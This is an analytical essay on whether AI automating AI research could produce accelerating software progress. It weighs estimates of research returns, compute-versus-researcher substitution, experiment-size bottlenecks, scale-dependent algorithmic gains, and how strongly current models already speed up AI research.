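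Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. One objection to the equation is that it treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this implies enough first-year students could do better AI research than the lead developer of the original GPT models.

Tadepalli models two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if each has a return above 1.

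The central estimate of the return to research is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it reflects how much published estimates disagree. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

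These figures leave out the compute for experiments and training. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. In a common economic formula, this gives labour a weight of one third, so doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed amount of experimental compute raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The effective return is therefore a third of r. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates also end up below 1.

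The correction relies on imperfect data. Ho and Whitfill measure research input partly by the number of published papers, and their figures for AI companies leave out ideas that came from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at these companies, so including it could raise the estimated return. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they discover.

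### Can researchers replace experiments?

A company with many more researchers could choose its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ. If σ is 2 and labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that keeps its costs down will use 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute well enough for progress to continue, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however many researchers there are. If σ is zero, adding researchers brings no extra progress unless compute also increases.

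Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They did it in two ways, with opposite results:

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

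Over these years, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that compute can replace labor. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of similar size became more expensive relative to wages. Measured that way, the growing share suggests that the companies couldn't do without such experiments. σ can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

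To count these experiments, Whitfill and Wu use

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If research compute is a third of training compute and tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000 and the company can run about 333 experiments. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they make the experiments and the largest model more powerful by the same factor. This is the fixed-share case in the table above.

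Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only data from 2020 onwards. The evidence that researchers can replace compute therefore depends heavily on these choices. The estimate for experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, but this offers limited reassurance because, for lack of data, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of experiments in their data changes only when x does.

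If σ is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, software-driven progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But if β were negative, human researchers could produce the acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Whether experiments can stay small

Davidson had already replied to this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts with a formula for the speed of progress when compute and labour count equally:

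speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is the amount of AI labour, and both are 1 today. ρ is another way to express substitution, equal to (σ − 1) ÷ σ. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ):

| ρ | σ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
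| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |

Studies of manufacturing suggest that ρ is around −0.4, which implies a low ceiling. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing, and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early, as efficient search already does. If ρ is in that range, limited compute would hardly slow an acceleration at first but could stop it later. Davidson based the estimate on judgement and conversations with researchers, not on measurements of AI research.

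A more important reply is that progress needs experiments, not compute as such. In the fixed-target case, where experiments stay at the same level of ability, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, it no longer matters whether one can replace the other, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

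Critics answer that the experiments have to be near the size of the largest models. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade if full-size runs were essential, but it didn't. At recent growth rates of fivefold a year for training runs and 3.3-fold for chips, the number of full-size runs the world's chips can support falls by about a third each year.

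This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it has two weaknesses. The leading companies' compute grew faster than the world's, so they lost fewer large experiments than the global figures suggest. And measured progress could have stayed steady because old ideas brought larger gains on larger models.

Whether the savings outrun the growth therefore depends largely on how far experiments can shrink relative to the largest run. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also identifies the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones as a key point of disagreement. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year while tests use a constant amount of compute, a test that now takes a thousandth of the largest run's compute would take less than a millionth after five years. Muon's success shows that small tests can find important methods,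 but the reversals with data filters show that such tests can also lead to bad choices across much smaller gaps in scale.

Davidson put the chance of a very fast acceleration at 10 to 40%, even with limited compute. Such an acceleration would be a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, without new chips.

### If training compute stops growing

Small tests can't help if the improvement itself only works in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Researchers usually assume that capability is A × T, where T is training compute, so better algorithms help at any scale. The alternative is

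capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T:

| A | T | Capability if gains don't depend on scale | Capability if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 450,000 | 202,500 |

Raising A from 100 to 1,000 does not increase capability while T stays at 100. When T then rises 4.5-fold, capability rises 20-fold. A researcher using the usual formula would attribute a factor of 4.5 of this increase to new algorithms and expect progress to continue after compute stopped growing, even though it would stop.

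Reality is less extreme. Forethought, citing Gundlach and colleagues, reports that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the budgets developers used, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The yearly gain would have been about 1.9-fold instead of 3.5-fold. At the slower rate, compute per gain in the fixed-target case with a β of 0 would fall by 47% a year instead of 67%. Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, so progress between such inventions may be much slower.

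But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues call this "directed technical change" and think it could allow rapid progress to continue on fixed compute. We can't settle the question from past progress, because leading developers have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of training compute.

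Scale dependence could even favour a later acceleration. Forethought notes that each increase in scale may make new kinds of improvement possible. If an acceleration began after training runs had reached 10³² operations, developers could then use methods that don't work at 10²⁷. They would therefore need a lot of additional compute before they could keep improving AI without adding more.

### How strong the feedback is now

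Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating with compute and human labour held constant. They do not need to know exactly how researchers and experiments combine. In their model, progress accelerates if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the effect of efficiency from how the index varies with training compute. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.

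There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research. The product exceeds 1 if each point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. At the threshold, those points would triple research effort, just enough to triple efficiency again in the same time.

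To estimate the actual effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up software engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

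The true average could well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and people's work is only part of research. If that work has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in it raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. According to METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa argues, based on how much code Anthropic's contributors produce, that coding agents alone more than double researchers' output. A doubling would be a little over 4% per point, before adjusting for the rest of research.

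But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the effect grew evenly from 2% for the first point to 16% for the last, the average would still be 9%, and the most recent models would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect probably is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude models from 2025 beat people 50% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute for coding agents also suggests that the company finds them much more useful than before.

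The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for all methods together, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and an effect of 9% would be enough. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which is plausible given the surge in agents, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a substantial acceleration.

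Progress could also accelerate at less than 15% per point if revenue from better AI keeps paying for more chips. That progress would be fast but not cheap, because each round would depend on buying more compute.

An acceleration might also be temporary, because some of the programs that AI improves most easily can be sped up only to a fixed limit. If a kernel already runs at half of a chip's top speed, research can make it at most twice as fast. Once such programs reach their limit, further progress depends on the parts of training that AI has not yet learned to improve.
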